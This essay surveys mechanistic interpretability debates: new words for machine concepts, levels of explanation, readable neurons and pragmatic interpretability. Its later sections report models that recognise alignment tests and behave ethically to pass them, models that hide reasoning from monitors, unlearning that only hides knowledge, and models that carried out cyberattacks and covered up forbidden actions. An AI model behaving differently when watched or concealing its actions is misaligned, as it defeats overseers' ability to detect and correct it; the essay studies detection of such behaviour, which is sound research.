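The stronger sceptical claim is that models use concepts people have no words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take this as their premise in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They mention AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts. The program may have recognised a pattern that human players had never noticed.

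Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. A search for familiar concepts would have missed these, which supports the premise that existing human concepts may not cover everything a model computes. But the grandmasters did learn them, which suggests that people can learn machine concepts, at least if they are already very good at the task.

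Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to invent words for such concepts, even when a concept looks familiar. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new name for it would remind researchers that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues partly accept the objection that a long enough description in ordinary English could do the same job, but they point out that a paragraph explaining what a house is would be a poor substitute for the word, because nobody could use it to form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

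In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, until a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" produces answers of the intended kind. They taught the small model Gemma-3-4B words for seven simple concepts this way, using examples of each concept but no definitions, and then asked it what the words meant. To check its answers, they replaced the new word in the request with the model's description or a synonym it had suggested.

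The scores below show how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. A score of 100 per cent means the model matched the examples.

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
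| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

One suggested synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because no person would take it to mean "brief".

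This problem affects any method that explains a model in English, including natural language autoencoders. Even if an explanation uses only familiar words, those words may correspond to something in the model other than what the reader takes them to mean.

A description can also produce the right behaviour without being a good definition. Gemma described its word for wrong answers as referring to answers with truncated sentences, missing words or a random assortment of characters. Such answers would certainly score badly, but that isn't what "incorrect" means. The 127 per cent in the table means that this description produced answers rated even more wrong than the training examples.

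English can express the concept in the "like" result as "use the word 'like' very often." The model had learned the concept but couldn't describe it. A model's poor description of a concept is therefore weak evidence that people lack the words for it.

Most of these experiments teach human concepts to a machine, but the first paper includes one small attempt to learn a concept from the machine. The researchers had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word to mean "good" according to those scores. When they used this word to ask for an "extremely good" answer, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When they asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one. The researchers had already seen that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word captured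 a real pattern in its scoring, but one that people can easily understand.

### When no short explanation exists

The AI Frontiers essay raises a different problem, the size of the model, which would remain even if every step inside it used a familiar concept. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind has to fit in about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth of the size. The essay argues that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, somebody could probably build a far smaller model that did the same thing.

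The deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, researchers would have solved the problem long ago. People also struggle to explain their own choices. For example, a driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces often can't say why.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole language model, but it is weaker against short explanations of particular behaviours. For example, simple wave formulas could replace most of the neurons in the modular addition network. The network was more complicated than its task required, as the argument would predict, but the short explanation was still useful.

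A description of a model can also be very long without using any unfamiliar concepts. A telephone directory has no short summary, but anyone can read any entry. If a model is large mostly because it stores facts and exceptions like these, people could understand any part of it without ever understanding all of it. Researchers could then explain a particular answer, but they couldn't rule out something dangerous in the parts they hadn't read.

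The essay's point about rare cases is harder to answer. A summary saves space by dropping exceptions, and safety failures often occur in those exceptions. On a small scale, Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional summary of a bracket model failed by dropping exceptions.

The essay recommends studying models as meteorologists study weather, by looking for higher-level regularities instead of following every molecule. It favours representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Representation engineering does not try to trace the steps of the computation, but it relies on human concepts as much as SAEs do. Steering a model successfully would not show which algorithm it runs, for the same reasons as with other interventions.

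### Descriptions that are true at their own level

Defenders of interpretability can accept that explanations leave things out, because all explanations do. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery.

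The distinction helps in describing the networks trained to add modulo 59. "It performs modular addition" is true of every network that gives the right answers, while "It averages two points on a circle" is true of some and may be false of others. The first description omits the circles and the second omits the individual multiplications, but these omissions don't make either one wrong. A description is wrong if what it claims at its own level is false. By this standard, leaving out rounding errors may be harmless, but an explanation of addition that leaves out the carry gets the algorithm wrong.

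In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to define when an explanation gets the algorithm right. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to a model, on some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations there, so matching only the final output is not enough. They want an explanation that someone could, in principle, write as a program and run.

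This definition rules out many plausible stories, since a vague account doesn't give any values to compare. But it would give a perfect score to the cross-layer transcoder that turned the XOR circuit into a lookup table, because comparing activations on unaltered inputs can't detect that kind of error. Causal abstraction can detect it, though it has problems of its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal, so their full account is stricter than this definition.

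They also conjecture that the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise are understandable to humans (the *principle of explanatory optimism*). The world contains regularities, and training data inherits them. A network that does well on new data must have captured some of those regularities, which makes a shorter description possible. For example, someone who knows the equation of a pendulum and its starting position doesn't need a table of its position at every moment.

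That reasoning makes it plausible that there is something to explain, but people won't necessarily understand a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a zip file may not help anyone understand the original. They also accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans, and that some of what networks learn is memorised answers or faulty heuristics. The principle covers only the algorithms that generalise, but a safety team may care just as much about the memorised answers and faulty heuristics.

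Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless the principle holds. Even if they are right, that doesn't make the principle true. The requirement also seems too strict for individual projects, since a researcher can learn how a model represents days of the week without assuming that every general rule in the model is understandable.

Dennett offers a more modest way to defend describing models in human concepts. One can predict a calculator's answers by treating it as if it represented the laws of arithmetic, whatever happens inside. Such a description is useful as long as its predictions hold. But it doesn't specify the steps, so it can't substitute for knowing the algorithm when someone wants to edit the model or predict how it will fail.

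### Readable neurons

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from researchers who have returned to studying single neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped start the circuits programme, believed for years that networks packed unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading.

The change of mind began with InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. They did not mix unrelated things more often, although the superposition hypothesis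 suggests they would.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

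Better tools account for part of the difference. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated functions because an earlier tool was applied only to the preceding text. In many of the cases that seemed unrelated, the neuron was detecting that "boat" would come next.

The percentages depend on how researchers treat weak activity, as Cammarata shows. The same neuron also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst has to decide whether these responses are one function or several, and whether to count weak responses at all. The latent labelled "climate change" was active on nearly every token, which is a reason to be careful with labels based only on the strongest examples.

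Readable neurons also don't always match existing concepts. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation. No English word covers all three, but the grouping makes sense to someone who knows how the neuron developed. The example supports both the case for new words and the case for optimism, since people can understand a category that their language has no name for.

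A catalogue of what activates each neuron would still miss the sceptic's loop counter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by studying what neurons do within circuits. They find that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Some have more than one mode, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. If these results hold up, they will weaken the claim that a network's basic parts are foreign to human thought. They don't yet show that people can follow how millions of readable parts work together.

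### Using whatever works

Other researchers have largely stopped waiting to learn whether human concepts can describe what a model computes. They take the pragmatic view that a method for looking inside a model is worth using if it performs a measurable task better than simpler methods, whether or not anyone has explained the model.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to this approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that the team would try to solve problems directly related to making advanced AI go well, and choose those where it had an advantage over other researchers. The same team had reported the disappointing results for SAE classifiers earlier that year.

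In one of their main examples, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the measured rate of bad behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

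*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this only partly fixed the problem but revealed something the tests alone had missed. A practical success like this can still depend on an interpretation. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test, but they did need the direction to affect what its name suggests. Subtracting it might also have made the model less careful in general, in which case the 8 per cent would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

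*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected single neurons in open models by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Training a classifier is probably the better choice when good labels are available, but neurons are useful when no labels exist.

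The same study found that comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training could reveal to an auditor behaviours that the training had hidden. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test that only asked the models questions could have missed this.

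Natural language autoencoders have a similar advantage when models don't say what they suspect. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a research digest, reports that the autoencoders detected signs of test awareness more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. But the autoencoders also detected these signs 4 per cent of the time in ordinary use, so a score just above 5 per cent would be very weak evidence of test awareness.

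Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, writes that the team's main goal used to be a full understanding of how models work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science, including describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

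One reason is that what a model writes may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needs to find out what led to them.

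These reasons explain why the work is urgent, but they are not evidence that a full decomposition is impossible. Goodfire's researchers drew a much more hopeful conclusion about decomposition in the same season. The urgency makes the translation into human concepts more important, because an investigator who has to explain an incident to the public will want a sentence such as "the model thought it was in a test".

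A recent Anthropic tool shows how translating a model's computation into human concepts can favour what people can read. The Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers by averaging how small changes in the activations affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that divides the activations into clusters and fits a separate map to each. Learned weights then combine the maps, mostly by discarding clusters that give poor readouts, and a filter removes spurious words. The new lens more reliably finds intermediate steps that a model uses in its reasoning, which is a better test than readability alone. But a poor readout doesn't show whether a discarded cluster is noise or holds something that the vocabulary can't express.

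### What would count against each position

The claim that models compute with concepts beyond human reach is hard to test because its supporters can always point to whatever nobody has explained yet. The claim would be much weaker if researchers wrote runnable explanations in ordinary terms that correctly predicted a language model's mistakes, its responses to interventions and its behaviour on new kinds of input. Somebody else would have to choose the behaviours, since researchers tend to publish the ones they managed to explain. More cases like that of the grandmasters, who learned a concept that was once foreign to them, would also count against the claim.

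Supporters of new words should expect a well-chosen word to control and predict models better than an English description of similar quality. If long descriptions worked just as well, including in combination with other concepts, new words would save space but add no understanding. Human experts as well as the model should write the descriptions, because the experiment with "like" showed how badly a model can describe something simple.

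Explanatory optimism has the opposite problem from the sceptics' claim, since any failure might only mean that researchers need more time. Small networks offer the fairest test. The best account of the card-shuffling networks still failed to fit many of them. If researchers spent years on small networks, with every input available and plenty of help from AI, and still could not explain many of them in a way people could follow, optimism about language models would be hard to defend. A steady fall in the number of unexplained networks would support that optimism.

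Researchers could learn the most about readable neurons by testing what the labels leave out. They could remove the weak and unexplained activity from a model and measure its performance on both common and rare inputs. If the model became much worse or behaved differently, the estimate that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job would be weak evidence of how much of the computation people understand.

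The pragmatic position makes the most modest claim and is the easiest to refute. Two teams could audit the same models with equal time and computing power, with only one team having access to the models' internals. If the team without access regularly found as many hidden problems, the interpretability tools would have failed by the pragmatists' own standard. Some of the models should have problems that arose by accident, because a tool that finds behaviours researchers planted may not find ones they never thought of.
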